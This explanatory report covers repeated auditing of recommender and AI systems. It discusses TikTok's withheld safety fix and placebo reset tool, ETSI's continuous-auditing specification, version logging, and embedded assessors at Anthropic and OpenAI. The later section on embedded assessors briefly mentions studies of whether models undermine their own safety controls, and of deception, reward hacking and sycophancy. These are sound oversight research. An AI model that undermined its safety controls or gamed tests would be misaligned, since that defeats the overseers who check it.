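A panel follows the same people or accounts over time, which removes the effect of changes in the mix of users. Suppose 1 in 100 of the videos the platform recommends to 13- to 15-year-olds is harmful, compared with 0.4 in 100 for 16- and 17-year-olds. If the younger group grows from a third of under-18 viewing to two-thirds, the overall rate rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in 100, even though the rate within each age group stays the same. A panel of the same teenagers would not show that rise. But its members get older, so a long panel also needs new recruits.

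#### Data access under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms for research on systemic risks, such as harm to minors. One is paragraph 12, which requires platforms to let eligible researchers use data that is already public on their services. Mosnar and colleagues cite this paragraph to justify using automated accounts, which TikTok's terms of service prohibit. That reading is generous, because the paragraph doesn't mention automated accounts.

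Under paragraph 4, researchers can seek internal data by applying to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves them, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025, list the results of A/B tests among the data that researchers may request. In an A/B test, a company compares two versions of a system on different users.

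Internal logs could solve much of the attribution problem. If they recorded which version of the model chose each video and which other videos were available, a researcher could tell whether the model had become more likely to choose harmful videos from similar options or had more of them to choose from. But Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to internal data only for studying risks in the EU, so it is little help to someone who wants to study a test on American users.

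#### Evidence from a holdout group

Twitter kept a holdout group of randomly chosen users on a feed without algorithmic ranking. According to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), Huszár and colleagues in 2022 compared this group with users on the ranked feed and estimated that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries. Since both groups used Twitter at the same time, a busy week for conservative politicians could not by itself have produced the difference. But Huszár and colleagues also found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification, so even a randomised comparison can give different answers for parties and for individual politicians.

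A holdout group is harder to maintain when engineers retrain a model every week. A recommender frozen in January has not been trained on videos from June, so its results will probably get worse as the year goes on. The gap between the groups will then include the effect of the old model's increasingly outdated training data as well as any change in how the new model treats people.

### TikTok before and after its US transfer

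On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced the transfer of its US service to a joint venture majority-owned by American investors. Users soon complained that the new owners were hiding political videos. Eight academics tested the complaint in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* They tracked public posts mentioning terms such as "trump", "epstein" or ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and compared them with posts mentioning "recipe" or "oscar".

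Posts on all these topics fell to almost zero on 25 January, and total views dropped sharply before starting to recover. TikTok blamed a server outage. The fall in posts about recipes as well as politics supports that explanation, because censorship should affect political posts more. A researcher who had tracked only political posts would have seen them nearly disappear three days after the transfer, which would have looked like strong evidence of censorship.

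The comparison can't detect subtler changes because the researchers had total views, not individual feeds. Good Authority acknowledges that TikTok could have hidden a few posts without affecting the overall trend. TikTok said it had not changed the algorithm since the transfer. Benjamin Guinaudeau, who led the analysis, told NPR that outsiders can't verify such statements, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

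The date of the transfer may also be the wrong date to study. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, still owns the algorithm, and the joint venture planned to retrain it on American users' data. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* explains that Oracle, one of the new investors, can audit the algorithm but can't block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. An audit that compares January with February could therefore find no change and miss a large one later in the year.

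#### Half a million observations of 67 accounts

After the transfer, Ibrahim and Girmay studied whether TikTok gave one side of a political conflict less reach, measured as views relative to an account's followers. Between 3 and 28 April 2026, they recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour, making 556,946 observations.

The difference between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian accounts looked overwhelming when every hourly observation was treated as independent (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰), but it was not statistically significant when each account was counted once (p = 0.81). A video's view count at three o'clock is nearly the same as at two, so recording it again adds almost no information. The 173,050 hourly observations on the chosen topics contained about as much information as 960 independent videos, and the videos came from only a few dozen accounts.

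The researchers then shuffled the political labels at random, which removed any real effect. The test on hourly observations still showed a significant difference 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the test on accounts. The pro-Palestinian accounts also had 3.6 times as many followers at the median as accounts on the other side, and they posted mostly in Arabic.

The study is a good warning about method, but it doesn't show that TikTok treats both sides equally. With so few accounts, it could rule out only fairly large differences in reach. It also has no measurements from before the transfer. Views depend on what the audience chooses to watch as well as on what TikTok shows them.

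*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) provides an earlier baseline from a 27-week sockpuppet audit. Some accounts first watched up to 400 videos from Republican creators and others up to 400 from Democratic ones, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. A neutral group in Georgia skipped this training.

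By contrast, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* found that on US politics, accounts gradually received more videos that opposed their views. The paper suggests that events in the country may explain this. The recommender could also have changed, and the method was different because language models now controlled the accounts. An auditor could check whether the method explains the difference by running the 2024 scripts again alongside the new accounts. If the old scripts still produced a Republican skew, the method would be the likely explanation. Otherwise, the auditor would still have to determine whether the algorithm or the news caused the change.

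### Which version did the auditor test?

All of these comparisons become harder if a platform runs several versions at once. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to avoid flooding users with harmful content, but kept about 10% of US users, some 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. Bloomberg revealed this from a confidential company document dated March 2023, and *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its report. According to the document, TikTok wanted to measure whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

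TikTok has confirmed that some of its tests leave part of its traffic on "the original experience". It denies that this makes the platform less safe for those users (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

An auditor who tested TikTok with one new account during that year would have had a 90% chance of getting the new version, if TikTok assigned new accounts in the same proportions. If TikTok chose the holdout group only from existing users, a new account could never have been in it. With a 10% holdout group, there is also an 18% chance that the two accounts in a pair get different versions. The auditor could then mistake a difference between versions for the effect of liking a video.

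A large random sample of users would include both versions, but its average could hide the problem. Suppose the video platform recommends 0.6 harmful videos in 100 to nine-tenths of its under-18s and 3 in 100 to the rest. The average is 0.84 in 100, so the platform meets its limit of 1 in 100 even though a tenth of its under-18s get three times the limit. An auditor therefore needs a list of the versions in use, and a result for each one that reaches many people. Testing every combination of versions would be impossible, because a platform that runs just 20 independent tests with two versions each has over a million.

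The companies that run these tests can usually tell who got which version. TikTok's document identified a 16-year-old from New York, who died by suicide in February 2022, as a member of the holdout group. The company reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks and found that almost 10% broke its rules. Another 73% broke no rules but dealt with themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles. The review stated that TikTok's protections "did not take effect on this user by design", as Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*.

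One person's history can't show how much the old version contributed to what he saw, or to his death. To study its effect on what he saw, researchers would need to compare the feeds of both groups using a measure that captures repeated exposure to harmful subjects, which TikTok had designed the withheld change to prevent. An audit that judges each video separately would miss repetition among videos that break no rule.

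### When the withheld change protects people

Withholding a safety measure from a comparison group is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the measure works. Such measures can backfire. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, reminders to rest increased late-night use. Without a comparison group, a platform could keep a harmful measure for years, and an auditor would struggle to check the platform's claim that it helped.

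This argument justifies a test of whether a safety change makes people safer, but it is a weak justification for a test of how much time, and therefore money, the company loses because of the change. A company may reasonably want to know that too, but its users bear the risk during the test.

Participants in medical trials normally consent, and researchers stop a trial early if one group is clearly coming to harm. New York's attorney general, who is suing TikTok, accuses it of running its experiments on teenagers in secret. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok's safety experiment* that two US senators asked the company why minors were in the control groups and gave it until 1 September 2026 to answer 13 questions.

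A group of 15 million is also hard to justify. If people used the app for an average of 90 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 90 minutes, a test with about 157,000 users in each group, roughly a hundredth as many, would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% change in average use. Larger groups help detect rare harms, but a company that expects its old version to cause serious harm has a strong reason not to leave anyone on it.

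New York also alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, a placebo version of Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that these users believed they had reset their feeds, but the feeds stayed the same. A TikTok product manager objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to provide transparency and control.

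The scientific reason for such a design is that people who reset their feed are probably more worried about it than people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the reset with the effect of being worried. But a platform can avoid that problem without deceiving anyone. It could tell users that their reset will take effect within a week, choose each user's day at random, and compare users whose feeds have been reset with those still waiting. A platform can also stagger a general safety change over a few weeks in the same way, though it would then learn little about long-term effects.

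Leaving minors out of a holdout group protects them, but an auditor then can't assume that the results apply to them. Sockpuppets, which are automated accounts that imitate teenagers in this case, could partly solve this problem. The platform could give all real users the safer version and keep the old one running only for sockpuppets. The auditor could then compare what the two versions recommend on the same day. This would show whether the new version recommends fewer harmful videos to accounts that behave the same way, but not how real teenagers respond to the change.

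## Continuous and event-triggered audit designs

Even if a platform lets an auditor compare its versions side by side, somebody has to decide when to measure and who does it. Fixed-interval audits take place on set dates, whatever has happened in between. Event-triggered audits start after a re-audit trigger, which is a change or warning sign such as a new model or a sudden rise in complaints. Continuous auditing collects and evaluates evidence all the time, mostly with software. A resident outside assessor belongs to another organisation but works inside the company for weeks or months, and can read internal records and question staff.

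### One year on the video platform

The video platform's January audit found 0.6 harmful videos per 100 recommendations to under-18s. The limit is still 1 per 100, and engineers still retrain the recommender every week. Suppose three things go wrong after the audit.

- In March, a faulty retraining raises the rate to 3 in 100. Two weeks later, another retraining happens to fix it.
- From 1 May, the rate creeps up by 0.02 points a week and passes the limit in the second half of September.
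- In October, videos appear in which AI-generated doctors recommend week-long fasts. The platform's rules don't mention them, so reviewers don't count them as harmful.

| Design | March fault | Slow rise | Fasting videos | Human judgements a year | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Missed | Found in January | Missed | 5,700 | The auditor |
| Event-triggered, four events a year | Probably missed | Found if an event falls in late autumn | Missed | 22,800 | The platform reports events, the auditor measures |
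| Continuous, 500 checks a week | Almost certainly found | Probably found by the end of October | Missed | 26,000 | Usually the platform |
| Resident assessor | Found if she looks at that week's records | Found if she follows the trend | Possibly found | No fixed number | The platform grants access |

The yearly auditor measures the rate herself and finds that it is about 1.3 in 100, some 15 weeks after the platform exceeded its limit.

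The event-triggered audit depends on its list of events. In this example, the platform must call the auditor when it introduces a new type of model, a new filter or a new feature, which happens four times a year, but not for weekly retraining. If the four audits fall on random dates, the chance that any of them coincides with the March fault is about one in seven. Adding every retraining to the list would require almost 300,000 human judgements a year.

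Under the continuous design, software draws 500 random recommendations a week and people judge them. They would expect to find about 3 harmful videos in a normal week and 15 in a week during the March fault. If the alarm is set to go off at ten or more harmful videos, the platform has a 93% chance of detecting the fault in its first week. To detect the slow rise, the auditor combines 12 weeks of samples. This design needs only slightly more human work than four event-triggered audits. It also produces occasional false alarms, because each weekly test could set off the alarm by chance.

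Only the resident assessor has a reasonable chance of finding the fasting videos. A moderator might show them to her, and she doesn't need a rule to see that they are a problem. But she can't look at everything, and she may not examine the right week in March.

#### When software does the judging

The platform could save most of this human work by letting a classifier, a model that sorts videos into harmful and harmless, judge every recommendation. Suppose it flags 90% of the harmful videos and 1% of the harmless ones. With a true rate of 0.6 in 100, it flags about 1.5 in 100, so the platform appears to break its limit. The auditor can correct for this:

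true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The correction works only while the classifier's error rates stay the same. If new slang made the classifier flag 1.4% of harmless videos instead of 1%, the corrected figure would rise from 0.6 to about 1.05 in 100, even though the recommendations were no worse. People therefore have to keep checking some of the classifier's decisions.

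A common objection to continuous measurement is that companies will optimise whatever the auditor measures. The platform's engineers could use the same classifier to block flagged videos before anyone sees them, and the measured rate would fall to zero. This would help children at first, because the true rate would fall from 0.6 to about 0.06 in 100. But creators would learn which videos get through. If the classifier eventually caught only half of the harmful ones, the true rate would be 0.3 in 100, and the measured rate would still be zero. To notice this, an auditor needs a measurement that the engineers don't train against, such as human checks of videos that the classifier has passed.

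### ETSI's procedure for continuous auditing

In January 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 008, which turns continuous auditing into a procedure. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) has six steps:

1. Scoping. The company lists the laws, standards, internal policies and customer demands that apply to the system. If they conflict, the law comes first, followed by harmonised standards (European standards written to support a law), and then by industry practice and company policy.
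2. Translation into metrics. The company divides the requirements into "quality dimensions" such as accuracy or privacy, identifies the risks in each, and writes a measurable requirement for every risk it has not simply accepted. Each requirement needs a metric, a method of measurement and a frequency. If there is a pass mark, the company has to justify it.
3. Evidence gathering. Software collects logs, data samples and details of the model, and takes the measurements.
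4. Automated findings. The software compares each measurement with its threshold and records any deviation.
5. Status updates. The system's status becomes compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, and a report links each result to the evidence behind it.
6. Follow-up. The company fixes the problem, and the next round of measurements tests whether the fix worked.

The translation step produces a single file that stakeholders can read to understand the audit and that also configures the monitoring tools. Stakeholders approve it at the start and again after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. They also review the regular reports.

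ETSI combines the fixed-interval and event-triggered designs. A new round of assessment can start on a schedule, after a system update, or in response to data drift, falling performance or a security problem. A round also starts every time the company deploys a new model, so the video platform would go through at least 52 rounds a year.

The EU's AI Act does not require this method, so for now providers can monitor their systems in other ways. ETSI presents it as a way to meet the act's aims, including monitoring throughout a system's life under Article 72, and says future harmonised standards will probably require continuous assessment.

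#### A worked example: forecasting demand

An annex to the specification describes a fictional company, ACME Retail Analytics, whose model predicts next week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop. If customers change their habits, the model's predictions may lead to too much or too little stock. ACME lists data drift as a risk to accuracy and robustness, and requires its staff to detect and address any significant drift.

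The metric is the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares the data the model learned from with the data it now receives. Analysts sort both sets into the same categories and calculate:

PSI = sum over all categories of (current share − training share) × ln(current share / training share)

If nothing has changed, the index is 0. Suppose half of all orders in the training data were under €20, but now a quarter are. Orders under €20 add 0.17 to the index and the rest add 0.10, for a total of 0.27.

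A common rule of thumb treats index values below 0.1 as stable, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift, and higher values as major drift. ACME sets its limit at 0.20. Its software calculates the index every day and whenever the company deploys a new model, and keeps the evidence for 365 days.

In the sample report for 1 to 7 August 2025, the index is 0.27 and has been over the limit for three days in a row. The software records a failure and changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)". ACME has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it scales the inputs.

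This is much faster than a yearly audit, and a similar check might have warned Instacart in March 2020. But the model makes weekly forecasts, so the shop will probably receive at least one more before the deadline. The example does not specify whether the shop should use that forecast.

The index also measures the model's inputs rather than its accuracy. A rival's discount could cut sales of a product before the model's inputs became unusual, and the index would stay low while the forecasts went wrong. ACME could measure the forecast error directly, because it learns the true sales within about a week. The example doesn't include this metric, even though accuracy is one of the two quality dimensions it is supposed to cover.

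The index compares current data with the training data, so it should fall once ACME retrains on recent data, whether or not the forecasts have improved. A recommender that learns from new data every week might never reach 0.20, however much its viewers had changed since January. To measure that change, the video platform would need to keep January's data as a second, fixed baseline.

#### The first audit still matters

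Continuous monitoring repeats any mistakes people made when they set it up. If the video platform's first definition of harmful content omits extreme dieting, 52 weekly reports will omit it too. The forecasting index has the same weakness. A value near 0 means only that new data resemble the training data, and both may be poor samples of customers.

A company therefore needs a sound initial audit of its definitions, data and measurements before it automates anything. This argument is correct, though firms that sell audits have a commercial reason to make it. It also supports repeating the initial audit from time to time, since a good definition can become outdated.

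### What changes from a traditional audit

ETSI compares its procedure with ISO 19011, the international guidelines for auditing management systems.

| Stage | Audit under ISO 19011 | ETSI's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The auditor identifies them for each audit | The company keeps a standing list |
| Planning | A plan for one audit | A file that configures the software |
| Evidence | Interviews, observation and documents from a set period | Logs, data and test results, collected automatically |
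| Findings | Often need the auditor's judgement | Comparison with fixed thresholds |
| Report | At the end of the audit | Regular updates |
| Follow-up | A separate check of the corrections | The next round of measurements |

The automated procedure is faster and more consistent, but it omits the interviews and much of the judgement, so it can miss harms nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about GPT-4o, but a system built on thresholds can't take such a feeling into account until somebody turns it into a metric.

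ETSI requires companies to review and update their metrics when the system, the requirements or the results change. This helps only after someone has noticed a new harm, so the video platform would still need moderators, user complaints or outside researchers to learn about the fasting videos.

### Who checks the company's evidence

Every round of ETSI's procedure ends with the same kind of report, which can be used in one of three ways. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records its own status. In third-party assessment, the provider gives an outside body access to the report and the evidence, and that body reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits the report and issues, renews or withdraws a certificate.

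ETSI describes an automated certification called a "living certificate". The certifier's software would read the provider's results continuously and could withdraw the certificate as soon as the results fell below the standard. This would solve one problem with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which is that they stay valid while a company replaces its models.

One objection is that a company monitoring itself is not independent. ETSI calls independence a fundamental requirement and relies on separate roles, objective measurements and openness to protect it. But in self-assessment, the same company is both the auditor and the subject of the audit. On all three paths, the company under audit defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and thresholds, and runs the measuring software. An outside auditor verifies or accepts those choices "where applicable".

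Another example in the annex shows how much freedom this leaves. An invented firm sells an assistant that summarises customer support tickets. The firm requires that no readable personal data appear in answers or logs, but its threshold allows such data in up to 0.5% of them. Its own engineers chose this threshold, partly because detection tools raise false alarms. The threshold may be sensible, but the engineers were setting a limit that their employer has to meet. In the sample report, the software finds personal data in 0.3% of answers and log entries and marks the system as conformant. If it checked 100,000 of them, that would be 300 possible leaks.

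Giving outsiders access to the results doesn't fully solve this. A certifier that receives a weekly figure of 0.6 in 100 can check that it is below 1 in 100, but can't tell whether the platform left some recommendations out of the sample. ETSI makes the provider responsible for the integrity of the evidence and the certifier responsible for the decision. The certifier could check the figure more reliably if it could draw its own random sample from the raw logs and have its own reviewers judge it.

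### Events that should trigger a new audit

A re-audit trigger only works if somebody can see the event, so each trigger needs a matching record.

| Trigger | Record that reveals it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces a model or redirects its name | A version identifier on every response | The supplier |
| The supplier changes a filter or default setting | A change notice and a configuration number | The supplier |
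| The operator retrains or reconfigures its own model | A change log | The operator |
| Users or content change | Regular statistics on the system's inputs | The operator |
| A measured value crosses a threshold | Dated measurements, with the version tested | The operator or auditor |
| People report harm | Complaints and incident reports | The operator |

These triggers concern whether an old measurement is still accurate. Whether the law also requires a new conformity assessment is a separate question.

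*Auditing a Moving Target* recommends auditing rented language models again when they change, rather than on a fixed schedule. Suppliers would have to announce changes, and every response would identify the model version that produced it. Facchini also wants auditors to test whole classes of models for a shared bias, so that customers know roughly what to expect when a supplier replaces one model with another.

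Facchini's experiments included one such event, when Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini tested the new model ten days later and found that it gave founders from elite universities 0.61 standard deviations more money, compared with 0.41 for the old model in September. An auditor who followed Google's changelog could have replaced the old figure within two weeks.

Event-triggered audits can miss a shift like the one in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the same premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17 standard deviations between September and October while the model's name stayed the same. Facchini found no explanation for the fall in the supplier documents examined. It may have been ordinary variation, or OpenAI may have changed how it served the model. Either way, an auditor who waited for an announcement would not have repeated the test. Event-triggered audits therefore need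 some scheduled tests as well, and Facchini also recommends that organisations continuously check the models they use.

#### What a version record has to contain

A version identifier should cover more than the model's trained parameters. An identifier for the parameters alone would not have changed when Anthropic gave Fable 5 a new safety filter. A supplier could add a second identifier for the filters, default settings and infrastructure, but customers would still have to trust the supplier to update both.

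The video platform controls its own recommender, so it can record much more. For each recommendation, its log could include the time, the model and filter versions, the user's test group, the video shown and the other videos the model could have chosen. An auditor could then calculate the rate of harmful videos for each version and group. These logs would also reveal a lot about individual teenagers, so the platform would have to restrict access and decide how long to keep them.

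That decision affects the audit too. In ETSI's customer support example, the company keeps its evidence for 180 days. If the video platform did the same, a regulator who opened a case in mid-November could not check anything from before mid-May, including the March fault. An auditor who comes once a year needs records going back at least a year.

#### What developers log now

Many developers don't yet keep the records that a fairness audit would need. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine learning projects on GitHub. The developers of all 85 showed some concern for fairness, privacy, security or explainability in their code or discussions. The researchers counted 5,733 uses of functions from 20 libraries designed for these purposes. Privacy accounted for 89.3% of those uses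 and fairness for 2.1%.

These shares don't measure how much developers care about each subject, because one privacy tool may need many more function calls than a fairness check. The projects' logs are more relevant to auditors. Developers commonly recorded performance, such as the average size of a model's errors, but not fairness between groups, the strength of privacy protection or the reasons for a model's decisions.

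The projects were public and their developers were already interested in responsible AI, so other public projects may log even less. Large companies may log more in private systems that the researchers couldn't see. Foalem and colleagues also drew up a list of what developers should log and asked practitioners to assess it. They got 22 replies, a response rate of 0.8%, so the list has little support beyond the researchers' own analysis.

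If a hiring tool's developer has tracked only average accuracy, an auditor can't calculate last month's gap between men and women from that figure. She might reconstruct it if the developer kept the individual decisions and the applicants' gender. Otherwise, she can only start measuring now. Companies therefore have to choose their metrics before they need them, which is hard to do for harms that nobody expected.

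#### Who can act on the result

Earlier proposals for continuous auditing assumed that one organisation runs and controls the system. Minkkinen and colleagues, according to Facchini, argued in 2022 that periodic audits do not suit systems that change, and proposed near-real-time checks inside the organisation that operates the system. Rai and colleagues (2026) called for a log of every change to data, models and decision rules that affects fairness. Facchini points out that such proposals assume that whoever monitors the system can also change it.

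The assumption holds for the video platform, whose engineers can withdraw a faulty recommender the same day, but not for a company that rents a language model. That company can notice that the answers have changed, but can't inspect the new model or restore the old one. It can still adjust its own prompts, change supplier or stop using the model for decisions about people.

ETSI's procedure offers a partial solution. A company can include a supplier's component in its own audit by having its software automatically query the supplier's assessment results. If the supplier's status changed to non-compliant, the company would learn of it at the next check. This works only if the supplier makes its results available for such queries.

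### Assessors who work inside the company

Logs record what a company decided to measure, but an assessor inside the company can also ask what it decided not to measure. The recent examples of this arrangement come from AI laboratories, where the aim is to check the safety of powerful models, but a video platform could use it too.

#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

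Anthropic supplied the team's six members with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require some redactions.

Those redactions were extensive. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

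Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under weaker terms. They based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. An assessor with more access will often learn more, but a larger share of the evidence may be too sensitive to publish. Readers then have to trust the assessor's judgement because they can't check the reasoning.

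The access did lead to a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic researchers were both very uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. ETSI's automatic comparison with a threshold would be hard to apply here, because even people with good access could not be sure whether the models had crossed it.

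The public learned of this concern 16 weeks after 15 July, long enough for a recommender retrained every week to go through 16 versions. A resident can warn the company much earlier, but a public report may still describe a system that nobody uses any more.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI began a similar programme in November. The principles for outside assessors that it published in September include giving the company time to fix problems before they publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a fault that is already harming users, who could protect themselves if they knew about it.

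OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work covers OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models (whether the models pursue the goals people intend). The programme has rules on scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

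The individual agreements give auditors less access than employees have. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. The nonprofit's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and review selected tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

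Transluce controls its own report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete version, so it would learn of serious problems in internal models that the public would not hear about. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

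Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls during training, testing and internal use. Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The project will take two person-years of expert time to study one type of risk at one company.

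These projects may be most useful for finding gaps in a company's own tests. Transluce's task is to judge whether OpenAI's evaluations measure what they should. An outsider with that task in early 2025 could have noticed that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a gap that running the existing tests more often would not have revealed.

#### Are residents independent?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the programme because it uses credible assessors and OpenAI started it voluntarily. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's,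 which supports the criticism. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people from AI laboratories. Gyges doubts that such relationships would meet the legal standard for a financial auditor.

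Gyges wrote this in September, before the October terms and METR's first reports under them. METR's public disagreement over the early-warning threshold is some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic, but the point about authority still stands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared resident assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor, though, while assessors invited by a company know that it can end the arrangement.

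In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what residents should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It announced that it and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an AI company that was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Residents may notice different things, which makes it hard to compare one resident's impressions in January with another's in November.

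At the video platform, a resident could therefore do more good by improving the weekly check than by replacing it. After a moderator showed her the fasting videos in October, she could ask the platform to count them as harmful. Reviewers could then recheck the stored samples from earlier weeks to find out when the problem began. If the platform refused, she could publish the refusal, provided her contract allowed it.

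## Statistical tests for audits that are repeated without end

Each weekly check on the video platform is another chance for bad luck to look like a fault. An ordinary test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing is wrong. If an auditor runs twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

In about 46% of years, the auditor would accuse a system that had not changed at all. With weekly tests, the figure is 93%.

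Retesting all the data collected so far whenever new data arrives can still raise the risk of a false alarm above the accepted level. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an analyst who accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm and uses an ordinary confidence bound. The false-alarm rate stayed within 10% when the analyst tested once, but soon exceeded it when the analyst retested as data arrived.

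The auditor could instead divide the 5% among the tests, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. The total chance of a false alarm then stays below 5%, but the twelfth test gets only about 0.001%, so detecting a problem that starts in December takes very strong evidence. An anytime-valid test avoids this because its false-alarm guarantee holds however many times the auditor looks at the data.

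### Betting against the system

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) imagine a sceptic who starts with one unit of wealth and bets that a system treats two groups differently. If her wealth grows large, the system is probably unfair. To limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%, she raises the alarm when her wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. The auditor draws independent pairs of applicants, one from each group, and bets 20% of her wealth on the first group.

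| Result of a pair | Probability | Wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first group's case approved | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 1.2 |
| Only the second group's case approved | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 0.8 |
| Both approved or both rejected | 50% | 1 |

Because gains and losses multiply, her long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

0.3 × ln 1.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.010 per pair

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so an audit needs about 300 pairs on average to raise an alarm. The number varies widely by chance, and about one audit in ten would need more than 600.

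If both groups had the same approval rate, a gain and a loss would be equally likely, and her average wealth would stay at 1. If 1,000 auditors each test a fair system and stop if they reach 20, they hold 1,000 units between them on average. If more than 50 of them reached 20 on average, those auditors alone would hold more than 1,000 units. So a fair system sets off an alarm at most 5% of the time, even if the auditors never stop looking. This result, called Ville's inequality, requires each auditor to choose her stake before she sees the next pair.

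A stake of 0.2 is the best one for this gap, but an auditor couldn't know that in advance. With a stake of 0.5, her wealth would tend to shrink even though the gap is real. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, up to 0.5 in either direction. Learning the right stake takes some extra pairs.

A test that lets the auditor check the results at any time also needs more data. A one-off test for a gap in this direction, planned for a fixed date, would need about 300 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. The betting test would need roughly 440, even with the best stake. The betting test makes sense for an auditor who will check repeatedly, but an auditor who will check only once should use the one-off test.

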